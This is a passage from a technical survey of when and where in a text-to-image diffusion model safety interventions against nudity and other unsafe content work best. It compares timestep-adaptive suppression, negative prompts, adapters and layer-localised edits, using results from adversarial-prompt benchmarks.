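The guarantee is even weaker for rare content. If a prompt gives an unsafe picture one time in a hundred, $W$ is 99 for the unsafe group, and the bound at $\epsilon = 0.1$ is 7.1. This is uninformative because total variation distance never exceeds 1. Choosing $\epsilon = 0.001$ lowers the bound to 0.07, but in the two-mode case it also moves the point at which the unsafe mode is sure to be settled from 1.36 to 0.72, which is later in generation.

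A narrow window in noise time can take up many denoising steps. A 50-step sampler that covers noise times from 7 to 0 in equal intervals spends about 17 steps in the exact window above, which is 2.3 units wide. If the sampler instead spaces its steps evenly in $e^{-t}$, it spends about 12 steps in the window for a mean of length 10 and about one step for a mean of length 100. An operator can't use the theory to choose steps without knowing the sampler's schedule and the distance between the modes, and nobody knows that distance for nudity or gore.

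### Evidence on unsafe pictures

There is less direct evidence on unsafe content than on ImageNet classes, and most of it concerns detection. In *Seeing It Before It Happens*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier on the noise predicted by Stable Diffusion 1.5 at step 5 of 50. It separated unsafe from harmless prompts with an average accuracy of 92.45 percent, including 93.94 percent on adversarial prompts, although it was not trained on any.

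Yang and colleagues' classifier may have learned to recognize the prompt rather than an unsafe picture, so its result doesn't show that the picture's unsafe content is settled by step 5. They trained it on 1,400 prompts from I2P and 1,400 everyday captions and labelled each example by its source, but most I2P prompts give acceptable pictures even without a safeguard. The denoising network also receives the prompt at every step, so its noise prediction contains traces of the wording whatever the picture becomes.

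Wukong, another detector that uses the network's early steps, provides a better test because its dataset has several images per prompt, generated from different random seeds, and each image is labelled individually. Its reported accuracy is comparable to that of filters that inspect the finished image, which suggests that much of the outcome is already detectable within about ten steps.

Unsafe content is not all decided at the same step. In the Detect-and-Guide experiments, memorized pictures formed much earlier than most of the nudity that the method could remove. Concept Corrector's success declined gradually as its check moved from step 10 to step 40. This could mean that nudity is decided over many steps in each picture, or over a few steps that differ from picture to picture, since an average over many pictures would look the same in both cases.

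### Deterministic samplers

The theorem assumes that denoising is random. Many samplers, including the popular DDIM, add no noise after the random start, so the prompt and the starting latent determine the whole image. In Beyler and Bach's example with two modes, a random sampler leaves the mode undetermined until the window opens, whereas with a deterministic sampler the starting point already determines it.

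To find the window of steps in which a feature is decided, some researchers save an unfinished picture and rerun the remaining steps many times to see how often the feature returns. With a deterministic sampler, every rerun gives the same picture, so every feature seems to have been settled from the start. Li and Chen note that adding noise to the finished picture and denoising it again still works, because the added noise is random.

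A safeguard can still change an outcome that the starting latent would otherwise determine. In the two-mode case with a mean of length 10, suppose the latent starts at 0.5 along the line between the modes, on the unsafe side. Without intervention, a deterministic sampler carries it to about 9.7. A push of −0.6 at the start would move it to the safe side, but at the end the push would have to be about −10. It is therefore useful for an operator to know how large a push each step requires.

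Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Path Cost, Unequal Output Effects*, measured something close to this in four image models with random samplers. They divided 128 steps into eight stages and applied pushes of equal strength to one stage at a time. The pushes ranged from a uniform shift to fine ripples. They defined strength by how easily a statistical test could distinguish the altered run from a normal one, so the same shift counts as a stronger push at steps where the sampler adds little noise.

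In the model JiT-B, pushes at the first stage had the largest effect for every pattern shown. In ADM, the most sensitive stage was the first for a uniform shift and the fourth for fine ripples. In DiT, it was the third for a uniform shift and the fifth for fine ripples. Coarse changes were therefore easiest at the same stage as fine ones or earlier, which fits the order in which features settle. However, the first stage wasn't always the most sensitive. Guo and colleagues tested simple wave patterns, so their results don't identify the best stage for removing a weapon or a nude figure.

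### Negative prompts take effect late

Even when intervening early would have a strong effect, a safeguard may not yet be able to locate the part of the image it should change. Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, using Stable Diffusion 2 with 30 steps. When "glasses" was part of the ordinary prompt for a picture of a woman, its attention map focused on her face within four steps. When it was the negative prompt, the map didn't reach her face until the eighth step.

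They attribute the delay to the way guidance combines the two prompts. At each step the network makes a separate prediction for each prompt from the same latent, and guidance combines the predictions only by subtracting one from the other. The negative prompt therefore can't affect the woman's face until the ordinary prompt has produced one.

To measure the delay more broadly, Ban and colleagues calculated the ratio between attention to the unwanted word and attention to the most closely related word in the ordinary prompt. Over ten prompt pairs and ten random starts, the ratio peaked at about step 5 for nouns. For adjectives such as "ugly", it levelled off at around step 10, once there was an object for the adjective to describe.

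A negative prompt has little effect if its attention reaches the target too late. In one successful removal, between steps 4 and 7, attention reached the place where a potted plant would form. In a failed one, it arrived at step 8, when the plant was nearly complete, and only small details changed. Removing an object took about ten steps when the negative prompt started at step 1, and about four when it started at step 6. Starting it after step 11 no longer worked.

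Applying a negative prompt only at the beginning can even make the unwanted object appear. In one example from Ban and colleagues, a picture generated without a negative prompt had no glasses, but it gained a pair when "glasses" was used as a negative prompt for only the first three steps. They call this reverse activation. According to them, subtracting an object's pattern from a plain background leaves a mark in the shape of that object, which the network continues to develop into the object after the negative prompt has gone.

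In five pairs of prompts, the ordinary prediction shifted towards the object when a negative prompt was present. Ban and colleagues also found that predictions at neighbouring steps were up to 99.5 percent similar, which they regard as a kind of momentum. This similarity is weaker support, because neighbouring latents contain mostly the same noise and would give similar predictions anyway. They illustrate reverse activation with two examples and don't report how often it occurs.

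The danger is greatest for a safeguard that acts early and then switches off. If the negative prompt stays on, it goes on to suppress the object it has helped to start. The Max preset of Safe Latent Diffusion, which pushes from the first step to the last, left fewer inappropriate pictures than any of the presets that wait. Waiting mainly protects the rest of the picture. When Ban and colleagues confined the negative prompt to steps 5 to 15, it removed the object in about 54 percent of cases, compared with 63 percent for all steps, but in 83 percent of comparisons the result was closer to the original picture. (Their table's caption reverses the two removal rates, but the ratio they report fits only this reading.)

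Step numbers from a 30-step sampler don't carry over to models that finish in one to eight steps. In *VSF*, Guo and Du (2025) used a negative prompt to try to keep a lake out of a winter landscape in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, with four steps. The lake remained and the colours became oversaturated. A late start can't fully explain this, because developers train such models to run without guidance, and adding it degrades the image regardless of timing. But with so few steps, a whole critical window can fall between one step and the next, leaving no step at which the safeguard could detect the object and still prevent it.

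## Is it better to intervene at some steps than at all of them?

A safeguard that acts at every denoising step may damage the picture even at steps where it removes little unsafe content. Most studies find that limiting or weakening it at some steps protects the rest of the image. There is less evidence that this also removes more unsafe content, and researchers disagree about which steps to choose.

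Bandara, Kumari and Cheung (2026) ran the most direct test in *Not All Steps Matter*. They took a method that acts equally at all steps, measured at which steps it was useful, and adjusted its strength to match.

### Spectral Nullification

That method is Spectral Nullification, which Bae and colleagues published in 2026. It blocks the paths by which a concept passes from the prompt into the image. In each cross-attention head, a matrix $W$ determines what a word's embedding adds to the image positions that attend to it. Singular value decomposition splits this matrix into a sum of simple components:

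$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Component $i$ measures how far the embedding points along the direction $u_i$, multiplies the result by the singular value $\sigma_i$, and adds that amount of the direction $v_i$ to the image features.

To find the components that carry nudity, the method compares the embeddings of prompts with and without it. Suppose that adding "nude" to a prompt moves the embedding by 0.5 along one component's $u_i$, and that this component has a singular value of 3. Its score is 1.5. A component with a singular value of 10 but a shift of only 0.02 scores 0.2. The method ranks the components of all heads together, takes the top 20 percent as the set $S$, and multiplies their singular values by $\alpha$:

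$$\widetilde{W} = W + (\alpha - 1)\sum_{i \in S} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

An $\alpha$ of 1 leaves the matrix unchanged, and an $\alpha$ of 0 removes the chosen components. Spectral Nullification normally sets $\alpha$ to 0 at every step. The change applies only during sampling, so an operator can switch it off.

### When a concept is active

A component can carry a concept strongly at one step and weakly at another, because the attention weights change as the picture forms. To track this, Bandara and colleagues ran Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 30 steps on pairs of prompts such as "A photo of a woman" and "A photo of a nude woman". At each step they took the difference between the two cross-attention outputs, averaged it over the image, and measured its size $\delta_i(t)$ along each $v_i$. The energy of the concept at step $t$ is

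$$E(t) = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i(t)^2}$$

With only two components, of sizes 3 and 4, the energy would be 5.

They measured 36 concepts, with six prompt pairs for each. Twelve were "content" concepts, including nudity, gore and weapons, twelve were objects, such as a church or a guitar, and twelve were styles, such as Picasso or watercolour. The table gives the average step by which each group had released 50 and 90 percent of its total energy.

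| Group | Half, SD 1.4 | 90%, SD 1.4 | Half, SDXL | 90%, SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 4.2 | 13.6 | 5.2 | 14.9 |
| Objects | 6.3 | 18.1 | 7.2 | 19.6 |
| Styles | 8.7 | 22.4 | 9.9 | 23.2 |

In both models, content fades first, then objects, then styles. The gap between content and objects is small. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, it is 2.1 steps at the halfway mark, with standard errors of 0.8 and 0.9. All three groups release most of their energy in the first half of generation.

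A general weakening of cross-attention doesn't fully explain the decay. Bandara and colleagues scored how well individual words aligned with the active components, then subtracted the average score of unrelated words such as "philosophy". The adjusted scores of words for nudity, churches and Picasso still started high and fell towards zero.

Low energy late in generation means that the word "nude" now adds little to a figure that earlier steps have already formed, and the picture may still contain nudity. Because the measure is an average over the whole image, it could also miss a late change to a small region, such as a wound.

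### A schedule in proportion to energy

Bandara and colleagues then asked how to spread the suppression over the steps. Let $s_t = 1 - \alpha(t)$ be the share suppressed at step $t$. Let $c_t$ be the strength of the concept's signal in the chosen components, and $g_t$ the strength of everything else that passes through them. They count removal as $\sum_t s_t c_t$ and damage as $\sum_t s_t^2 g_t^2$, and look for the least damage that still achieves a required removal $R$. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives

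$$2 s_t g_t^2 = \lambda c_t, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s_t = \frac{\lambda\, c_t}{2 g_t^2}$$

where $\lambda$ is a constant that makes the removal come out at $R$. If $g_t$ is the same at every step, the best suppression is proportional to $c_t$.

If three steps have concept signals of 4, 2 and 1, $g_t$ is constant at 1, and the required removal is 4.2, then uniform suppression of 0.6 is enough, since 0.6 × 7 = 4.2. The damage is 3 × 0.36 = 1.08. Suppression proportional to the signal, at 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, also removes 3.2 + 0.8 + 0.2 = 4.2, but the damage is 0.64 + 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.84, or 22 percent less.

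The working method, Timestep-Adaptive Spectral Nullification (TASN), uses the measured energy in place of $c_t$:

$$\alpha(t) = 1 - (1 - \alpha_{\min})\left(\frac{E(t)}{\max_{t'} E(t')}\right)^{\gamma}$$

The main experiments set $\alpha_{\min}$ to 0 and $\gamma$ to 1. At a step where the energy is 2 and the peak is 5, $\alpha$ is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so a singular value of 3 is reduced to 1.8. At the peak, it is reduced to 0. TASN also does not change any component whose contribution is less than a tenth of the largest one at that step.

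The derivation assumes that the other information passing through the components stays constant. To check this, Bandara and colleagues compared how much $g_t^2$ and the energy varied over the 30 steps. The standard deviation was 9.4 percent of the mean for $g_t^2$ and 67.1 percent for the energy.

However, the derivation doesn't justify combining the two changes, so the combination needs experimental support. The derivation defines damage as the loss of information outside the concept's active components. Once TASN suppresses only those components, this damage is zero at any strength, so the formula gives no reason to weaken the suppression at low-energy steps.

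### The test on adversarial prompts

To test whether timing matters, Bandara and colleagues applied ordinary Spectral Nullification in one window of steps at a time. They used P4D, a set of adversarial prompts for nudity, and counted an attack as successful if NudeNet detected nudity. They measured the CLIP score on 1,000 everyday captions.

| Setting | Share of energy | Attack success | CLIP score |
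|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | – | 69.76% | 31.54 |
| Steps 0–5 only | 43% | 37.85% | 31.47 |
| Steps 5–10 only | 23% | 57.64% | 31.41 |
| Steps 10–20 only | 22% | 63.18% | 31.24 |
| Steps 20–30 only | 12% | 67.43% | 31.12 |
| All steps, 20% of components | 100% | 18.54% | 30.64 |
| All steps, 8% of components | – | 43.27% | 31.16 |
| TASN | – | 10.93% | 31.37 |

Comparing the windows of denoising steps gives the clearest evidence on timing, because the method and components are the same in each. Treating the first five steps lowered attack success by 31.9 points, compared with 2.3 points for the last ten.

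Late suppression also lowered the CLIP score on ordinary captions more than early suppression did, by 0.042 for each treated step in the last window compared with 0.014 in the first. Differences this small could partly be noise, but if they are real, the damage per step varies, whereas the derivation assumes it is constant. In that case the exact solution, which divides by $g_t^2$, would concentrate suppression in the early steps even more than TASN does.

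The last two rows have nearly equal budgets. Bandara and colleagues define the budget as the number of suppressed components, weighted by the strength of suppression and summed over the steps. Full Spectral Nullification suppresses 1,638 components at each of 30 steps, for a total of 49,140. TASN's total is 19,068, and the uniform method's is 19,650 when it suppresses only 8 percent of components. At that budget, attack success was four times as high with the uniform method as with TASN.

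The paper concludes that TASN's advantage comes from timing. But the 8 percent version also leaves out most of the components that TASN can choose from, so the two runs differ in which components they treat as well as when. The paper doesn't report a cleaner comparison, which would keep all 1,638 components and suppress each by about 39 percent at every step.

### Why would less suppression remove more?

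TASN suppresses only components that the full uniform method also suppresses, and it suppresses many of them less. Yet it lowered attack success from 18.54 to 10.93 percent. The theorem can't explain this drop, because by its measure of removal, full suppression at every step already removes as much as possible. The theorem guarantees only less damage.

The window results make the drop more puzzling. The reductions in attack success from the four windows add up to 52.9 points, close to the 51.2 points from treating all steps together. Each window helped, including the last, so weakening the intervention in the later ones should have left slightly more nudity.

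One possible explanation is that the broad set of components carries more than nudity. If some of them also add clothing or setting, removing them throughout generation might leave a figure wearing less. The results for TASN's two parts are compatible with this explanation: varying only the strength gave an attack success rate of 12.76 percent, and narrowing only the set of components gave 11.71 percent, so either way of sparing some components achieved most of the improvement. Nobody has checked what the spared components contain.

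The two figures may also come from different protocols. The P4D rates for Spectral Nullification and the older methods all match a whole number of prompts out of 205, such as 38 out of 205 for 18.54 percent. No whole number out of 205 gives 10.93 percent or the rates for the separate windows. Bandara and colleagues may have averaged several runs of their own and taken the other figures from earlier work. If so, different random starts or settings could explain part of the 7.6-point gap, but they are unlikely to explain the much larger differences between windows.

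Results from other methods are mixed. Example-Based Spatial Guidance left more full violations without its trigger, while Safe Latent Diffusion removed the most when it acted at every step. Reducing suppression in TASN also has mixed effects. Setting $\gamma$ to 0.5, which suppresses more at the low-energy steps, lowered attack success further, to 9.88 percent, but also lowered the CLIP score to 31.07.

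TASN did better than uniform Spectral Nullification on every set of adversarial prompts and in all three groups of concepts. Its lead over other methods is less consistent. The Strong preset of Safe Latent Diffusion did about as well as TASN on P4D, at 11.71 percent, and better on MMA-Diffusion, at 7.70 percent against TASN's 12.23 percent. TASN's main advantage over that preset is its higher CLIP score, 31.42 against 30.58 in the tests that erased content concepts.

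### Methods that wait

Several methods that train the model leave the earliest steps unchanged. ANT, a fine-tuning method from 2025, preserves the model's early predictions and reverses the direction of guidance in the middle and late steps. SDErasure, from 2026, uses the diffusion model itself as a classifier to find the steps that matter most for a concept, and fine-tunes only those. In tests by Bandara and colleagues, attack success on P4D was 32.46 percent for ANT and 17.68 percent for SDErasure. On the three versions of Ring-A-Bell, it was above 60 percent for both. Both methods preserved the CLIP score well.

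Gong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, train small add-on networks, called adapters, on intermediate noise levels (400 to 800, where 1,000 is pure noise). In a 50-step run with evenly spaced levels, these are roughly steps 10 to 30. They reason that noisier states contain too little meaning to correct and that later states leave too little room for change.

When the model generates a picture, two gates control each adapter. The first measures how much of a layer's current features lies along the directions associated with the concept. The second depends on time:

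$$\eta(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,t - t_{\text{start}}}}$$

Here $t$ counts down as denoising proceeds, and $t_{\text{start}}$ is a switching point that Gong and colleagues choose for each concept. The gate is 0.05 three steps before this point, 0.5 at the point, and 0.95 three steps after it. Both gates multiply the adapter's output, so if the first is 0.84 and the second is 0.5, the adapter acts at 42 percent of full strength.

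Gong and colleagues found that switching earlier removed the target more completely but did more damage to similar concepts and to image quality, while switching later risked leaving the target in place. They therefore chose a compromise switching point for each concept.

The test of GRACE's gates shows a benefit only for the rest of the picture. Without gating, FID on preserved concepts rose from 19.27 to 27.50 and the CLIP score fell from 25.38 to 22.15. The nudity rate was zero with and without gating, so the test was too easy to show whether gating affects removal. Under an attack that searches for adversarial embeddings, 41.5 percent of GRACE's pictures still contained nudity, so repeating the comparison under that attack would have shown whether the gates weaken the erasure.

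### Adjusting to each picture

TASN computes its schedule before generation, so every image gets the same schedule for a given concept. Other methods set the strength based on the image being generated.

The dynamic negative guidance of Koulischer and colleagues, who objected to a constant guidance scale, does this with a probability. Let $p$ be the probability that the unfinished picture will end up showing the unwanted content. Bayes' rule then gives the exact weight for the push away from that content:

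$$\text{weight} = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The weight is 0.11 when $p$ is 0.1, 1 when $p$ is 0.5 and 9 when $p$ is 0.9. The rule does not single out any step. It acts early if the content becomes likely early, and hardly acts if the content never becomes likely. The difficulty is estimating $p$ while the picture is still noisy.

*Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* instead trains a small network to set the strength of the correction. Every 5 steps out of 50, the network picks a value between 0 and 1 based on the partly generated image. Training rewards it for lowering an estimate of how unsafe the picture is, and penalizes strong corrections and large departures from the original picture. A final reward covers image quality and the match to the prompt.

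The learned method's correction fixes a weakness of Safe Latent Diffusion, which ignores some elements because of the sign of a difference. If the prompt pushes a prediction by −0.10 and the unsafe description pushes it by −0.14, both pushes have the same sign, so the learned method counters the smaller one.

Fixing the strength at 0.5 instead of adapting it raised the expected worst result in a batch of 25 ordinary prompts from 68 to 76 percent inappropriate images, and raised FID from 15.76 to 17.21. This supports adapting the strength, but it doesn't show that some steps are better than others, since both versions acted at the same steps. Safety declined slowly as the interval between checks grew from one step to five, then sharply at six, because unsafe content had more time to develop before the next correction.

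The experiments also included attacks that introduced unsafe content partway through generation. With the safeguard on, 28 percent of pictures were inappropriate when the attack began after 15 of the 50 steps, 33 percent after 25 and 48 percent after 35. Unsafe content introduced late was therefore the hardest to correct. Without a safeguard, the attack after 35 steps still made 65 percent of pictures inappropriate, so a safeguard that switches off after the early steps would miss it.

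*Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) adds a controller to an existing safeguard. At each step, the controller compares the available corrections with the direction in which the prompt is pushing. It then applies a correction in full, applies it without the part that overlaps with the prompt's harmless content, or adds nothing. After 72 percent of the steps, the controller starts to reduce what it adds, while the original safeguard continues to run. With 50 steps, the reduction starts after step 36, reaches 50 percent by step 43 and levels off at 85 percent around step 48.

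Adding the controller to SAFREE, which filters the prompt, lowered attack success on MMA-Diffusion from 60.1 to 16.7 percent. Human annotators who didn't know which method had made each picture put the rate at 13.1 percent. Replacing the controller's rules for strength and timing with SAFREE's own raised attack success to 49.2 percent, the largest effect of any single replacement. The fade-out can't be the main reason, because it only weakens the added correction. Replacing any one of the other four parts also raised attack success, to between 39 and 46 percent, so the parts seem to depend on each other.

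The same experiments included Safety-Guided Flow, a 2026 method that pushes unfinished pictures away from unsafe reference examples. In *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing*, Choi and Yoon (2026) credit it with identifying a critical time window when safety guidance should be active, and cite it as evidence that early intervention matters most. Added to SAFREE, it lowered attack success on MMA-Diffusion to 42.3 percent. Its FID on everyday captions was 23.73, slightly better than SAFREE's 25.29, so this kind of guidance doesn't necessarily damage ordinary pictures.

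### A case study that points to later steps

One study of diffusion transformers appears to find the opposite. In *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) steer a model with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a combination of a few features. They report in an appendix that intervening at "later diffusion timesteps" strengthened the safety effects and changed the picture more.

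Xue and colleagues present a case study on what appears to be a single prompt, for an old photograph of a zombie apocalypse, and report no rates. It is also unclear what they varied. They write that pictures often became safer at later timesteps even without intervention, which makes little sense if "timestep" means the moment of intervening. They describe their best setting as a steering strength of 0.6 with "50 steps", so they may have changed the total number of denoising steps, in which case the result doesn't show when to intervene. They list the effect of individual timesteps among the things they didn't determine.

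### Which disagreements are real

Some of the apparent conflict comes from differences in how the papers number denoising steps. GRACE counts down as the noise is removed, so timestep 800 is early. The learned method also counts down, so an attack at timestep 15 comes late, with only 15 steps left. Bandara and colleagues count up from the noisy start.

The best time to intervene also depends on the tool. Spectral Nullification reduces what the prompt adds to the image, so it works best while the prompt is still adding the concept. A negative prompt or an image classifier responds to what has already formed, so it works only once there is a recognizable figure. Safe Latent Diffusion's Strong preset normally does nothing for the first 7 of 50 steps, about the same fraction of generation in which content concepts release half their energy. If the P4D tests kept that setting, the preset matched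 TASN's result while skipping the steps that matter most to TASN.

The choice of concept explains a little more. A safeguard against a style may need to stay active for longer than one against nudity, because it takes 22 of 30 steps for 90 percent of a style's energy to appear. GRACE allows for such differences by using separate switching points.

GRACE and *Not All Steps Matter* agree that acting earlier works better for removal. However, Bandara and colleagues found that treating the early steps did the least damage, while Gong and colleagues found that starting early did the most. ANT protects the early predictions because of the same concern about damage.

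Differences in measurement could explain part of this disagreement. Bandara and colleagues used the CLIP score on everyday captions, which stays high even if a picture changes completely, as long as it still fits its caption. Gong and colleagues used FID against the original model's pictures and also looked at similar concepts, so they would notice a changed layout. GRACE also keeps its adapters on once they have started, so starting earlier means intervening at more steps, whereas each window in the P4D test had a fixed length. Nobody has moved a window of fixed length through the whole process and measured removal, damage to similar concepts and change from the original picture together. It therefore remains unclear whether intervening at early steps does little damage or whether the CLIP score fails to measure it.

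### When there are only a few steps

Many newer models generate a picture in only a few steps, which leaves little choice of when to intervene. They use flow matching, which trains the network to predict a velocity, the direction and speed from the finished picture towards noise. The sampler follows this velocity backwards, and it can take large steps because the paths are nearly straight. MeanFlow models predict the average velocity over a whole interval, so they can generate a picture in four steps or even one.

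Choi and Yoon explain why generating an image in only a few steps causes trouble for step-by-step guidance. Most such methods rely on many small corrections that add up. In a one-dimensional example with 20 steps, small pushes moved most unsafe paths into the safe region. With two steps, the same kind of guidance left some paths in the unsafe region. Larger pushes can force the latent away from anything that looks like a real picture. An operator also can't protect quality by guiding only in an early window, because with so few steps the guidance has to act at nearly all of them.

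Their method, VESFlow, computes how the velocity would change if the model could produce only safe pictures. At each step it estimates the finished picture $\bar{x}$, and a classifier gives the probability $g$ that this picture is unsafe. The correction to the velocity is

$$\Delta v = \frac{t}{1-t}\cdot\frac{\nabla g(\bar{x})}{1-g(\bar{x})}$$

where $t$ is 1 at the noisy start and 0 at the end, and $\nabla g$ is the direction in which the picture becomes more unsafe. Because the sampler moves against the velocity, adding this term makes the picture safer.

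Both fractions control the strength. The second works like the weight in dynamic negative guidance and multiplies the gradient by 1.1 when the classifier's probability is 0.1 and by 10 when it is 0.9. For a picture that is clearly safe, the gradient is close to zero, so the correction nearly disappears.

The first fraction gives the early steps more weight without requiring a choice of window. With four evenly spaced steps, at times 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, the last three get weights of 3, 1 and 0.33. The formula would give the first step an infinite weight, so Choi and Yoon cap it.

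On a four-step MeanFlow model, VESFlow reduced attack success to 15.2 percent on Ring-A-Bell and 7.5 percent on MMA-Diffusion, as measured by NudeNet. To save time, it first compares the prompt with a list of unsafe words and skips the correction if the similarity is low. This filter doesn't use the image, so a harmful prompt that resembles none of the listed words would get no correction at any step.

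The early weighting also relies on the classifier when it has the least information. At the first step, the estimated picture is roughly an average of everything the prompt might produce. If half of those pictures were unsafe, the classifier might still rate the blurred average as safe, and the most heavily weighted correction would be close to zero. A 50-step sampler could recover at the next step with little harm done, but a four-step model would already have completed a quarter of the generation.

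## Which layers, attention heads or internal features should be changed?

An operator can choose where in the network to intervene, as well as when. Researchers first look for the parts that carry the unwanted concept.

### Searching layer by layer

Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, adapted a search called causal tracing from research on language models. It compares three runs of Stable Diffusion on one prompt, such as a request for a house in the style of Van Gogh:

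1. The model runs normally, and the researchers save the output of every layer.
2. They add random noise to the embedding of "Van Gogh", and the style disappears.
3. They keep the noise but replace one layer's output, at every denoising step, with the saved output from the first run.

If the style returns in the third run, that layer is enough to supply it. Basu and colleagues repeated the third run for each layer and used the CLIP score to check whether the picture matched the prompt again.

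"Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models" divided the U-Net into 70 layers and found that many of them could restore a concept, but which ones did so depended on the kind of concept. The first self-attention layer, for example, restored style but not objects, colours or actions. In the text encoder, only the first self-attention layer mattered for all four kinds, at the last token of the phrase describing the concept. The paper's editing method, Diff-QuickFix, therefore changes that layer, using a formula that takes under a second.

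In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) found this single place in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, which use one CLIP text encoder. They did not find it in SDXL, which uses two, or in DeepFloyd, which uses T5 instead.

They therefore tried a second kind of search, which replaces information instead of restoring it. Most cross-attention layers receive the full prompt, but a few adjacent ones receive a version with "painting" in place of the artist's name. If the style disappears, it must have entered through those layers. They looked for the smallest group of layers that had this effect. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, two layers starting at layer 8 controlled style, and two starting at layer 6 controlled objects. In SDXL, which has 70 cross-attention layers, three layers starting at layer 45 controlled style, and five starting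 at layer 15 controlled objects. In DeepFloyd, the location depended on the prompt. It was layer 6 for the British monarch and layer 12 for the American president.

The 2023 search found cross-attention layers mostly unimportant, whereas the 2024 search found that a few of them control the result. Both findings can be right because the tests measure different things. If a concept needs two layers together, restoring one doesn't bring the concept back, but replacing either one removes it. If either layer is enough by itself, restoring one brings the concept back, but replacing one has no effect.

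The 2024 figures probably overstate how much the chosen layers differ from the others. Basu and colleagues chose the group whose pictures had the lowest CLIP score for the unwanted style, then reported that same score as evidence. SDXL has 68 candidate groups of three layers, and the lowest of 68 noisy scores will look low even if no group is special. Their human study is better evidence. Five people compared pictures made with and without the replacement and confirmed the change in 92.6 percent of cases.

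### The same search in diffusion transformers

Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, avoided this problem by choosing layers on one set of prompts and testing them on another. They first ranked the blocks of a transformer by how much the words for a concept contribute to the image. For word $j$ and image position $i$, the contribution is

$$\text{cont}_{ij} = \Big\lVert \sum_h a_{ij}^h\, v_j^h\, W_o^h \Big\rVert$$

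where $a_{ij}^h$ is the attention weight in head $h$, $v_j^h$ is the word's value vector, and $W_o^h$ is the matrix that turns the head's result into the layer's output. The measure accounts for how much information passes through as well as how strongly a position attends. With one head, an attention weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes only 0.09, while a weight of 0.5 on a vector of length 2 contributes 1.

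They then gave the highest-ranked blocks a neutral prompt and checked whether the concept disappeared. In PixArt-α, four blocks were enough to remove about 80 percent of the artists' styles they tested, but Picasso's style typically took six to eight blocks and Van Gogh's around twelve. In Flux, copyrighted characters, famous places and celebrities disappeared much more easily than animals. SANA concentrated most concepts in a narrow set of blocks, while PixArt-α spread them more widely. An operator would therefore need to repeat the search for each model, and probably for each concept.

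### Editing the first block but aiming at the last

High-Level Representation Misdirection (HiRM) is the method from Lee and colleagues that changes only the first block of the text encoder but aims at the output of the last. They chose the first block because causal tracing had located concepts there. Training compares the last block's output with a target, traces the error back through the frozen blocks in between, and adjusts the first block to reduce it. The version with random targets minimizes

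$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\lVert h_t - k\,\hat{r}_t \big\rVert^2$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens, $h_t$ is the last block's output for token $t$, $\hat{r}_t$ is a random vector of length 1, and $k$ is set to 500.

Setting the training target at the first block's own output would overwrite basic features that many words share. If the target is set at the last block, where the meaning of the whole phrase forms, training can result in any change to the first block that spoils that meaning, including one that does less harm to other words.

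A second version replaces the random target with a meaningful one. To erase Van Gogh, it moves the output for "Van Gogh" towards the output for "painting". Nudity has no obvious broader category, so Lee and colleagues computed a target instead. They took the difference between prompts such as "naked woman in the apartment" and "woman in the apartment", and subtracted it from the output for a nudity prompt. Training on nudity uses a single prompt that lists related terms, with no harmless examples to protect other content.

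An experiment to choose the target kept the update in the first block and varied the part of the model that training targeted. Each block has an attention part followed by a feed-forward part, and the experiment tested both, using random targets.

| Target of training | Images with nudity | CLIP score, everyday captions |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 24.81% | 31.0 |
| First block, feed-forward output | 0.75% | 18.72 |
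| Second-to-last block, attention output | 3.54% | 29.52 |
| Last block, attention output | 2.47% | 30.14 |
| Last block, feed-forward output | 13.10% | 29.99 |

Targeting layers near the end clearly protects ordinary pictures, but the case for the last block in particular is weaker. Repeating its best setting with other random seeds gave nudity rates from 2.04 to 3.33 percent, so its lead over the second-to-last block is small. The explanation that meaning forms at the end also doesn't account for the last row, because the feed-forward output comes even later and was a much worse target.

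The 931 prompts used for this choice are part of I2P, on which HiRM is also scored, so its I2P result is somewhat inflated. Nudity there fell from 17.8 to 0.66 percent for the version with meaningful targets. The adversarial prompts from MMA-Diffusion are a fairer test. On these, the share of images with nudity fell from 67.9 percent to 8.0 with random targets and 3.3 with meaningful ones, compared with 21.2 for Diff-QuickFix. On everyday captions, the CLIP score fell from 0.315 to 0.304 with random targets, 0.306 with meaningful ones and 0.289 with Diff-QuickFix.

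Because HiRM doesn't change the denoising network, an operator can move the edited text encoder to another model that uses the same encoder. In Flux.1, the version with random targets reduced the nudity rate on MMA-Diffusion from 25.4 to 9.7 percent without lowering the CLIP score. On I2P, the rate fell only from 4.49 to 3.23 percent. Flux.1 also encodes the prompt with T5, which HiRM doesn't change, and this probably limits the effect.

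Combining edits is harder. When Lee and colleagues trained separate edits for six styles and averaged them, recognition of the remaining styles fell to 65.6 percent. They attribute the drop to the simple averaging and expect better merging methods to help.

### Splitting a layer into features

A layer's output mixes many concepts in the same numbers. A sparse autoencoder separates them into many features, each meant to represent something recognizable. *SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) used such features to erase concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.5.

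Their autoencoder reads the 1,280 numbers at one image position, called $x$, and computes

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

The list $z$ has 20,480 features. TopK keeps the largest 32 and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the matrices and the offset $b$ so that $\hat{x}$ reproduces $x$ as closely as possible. It uses activations from 81,600 prompts at all 50 denoising steps, without concept labels.

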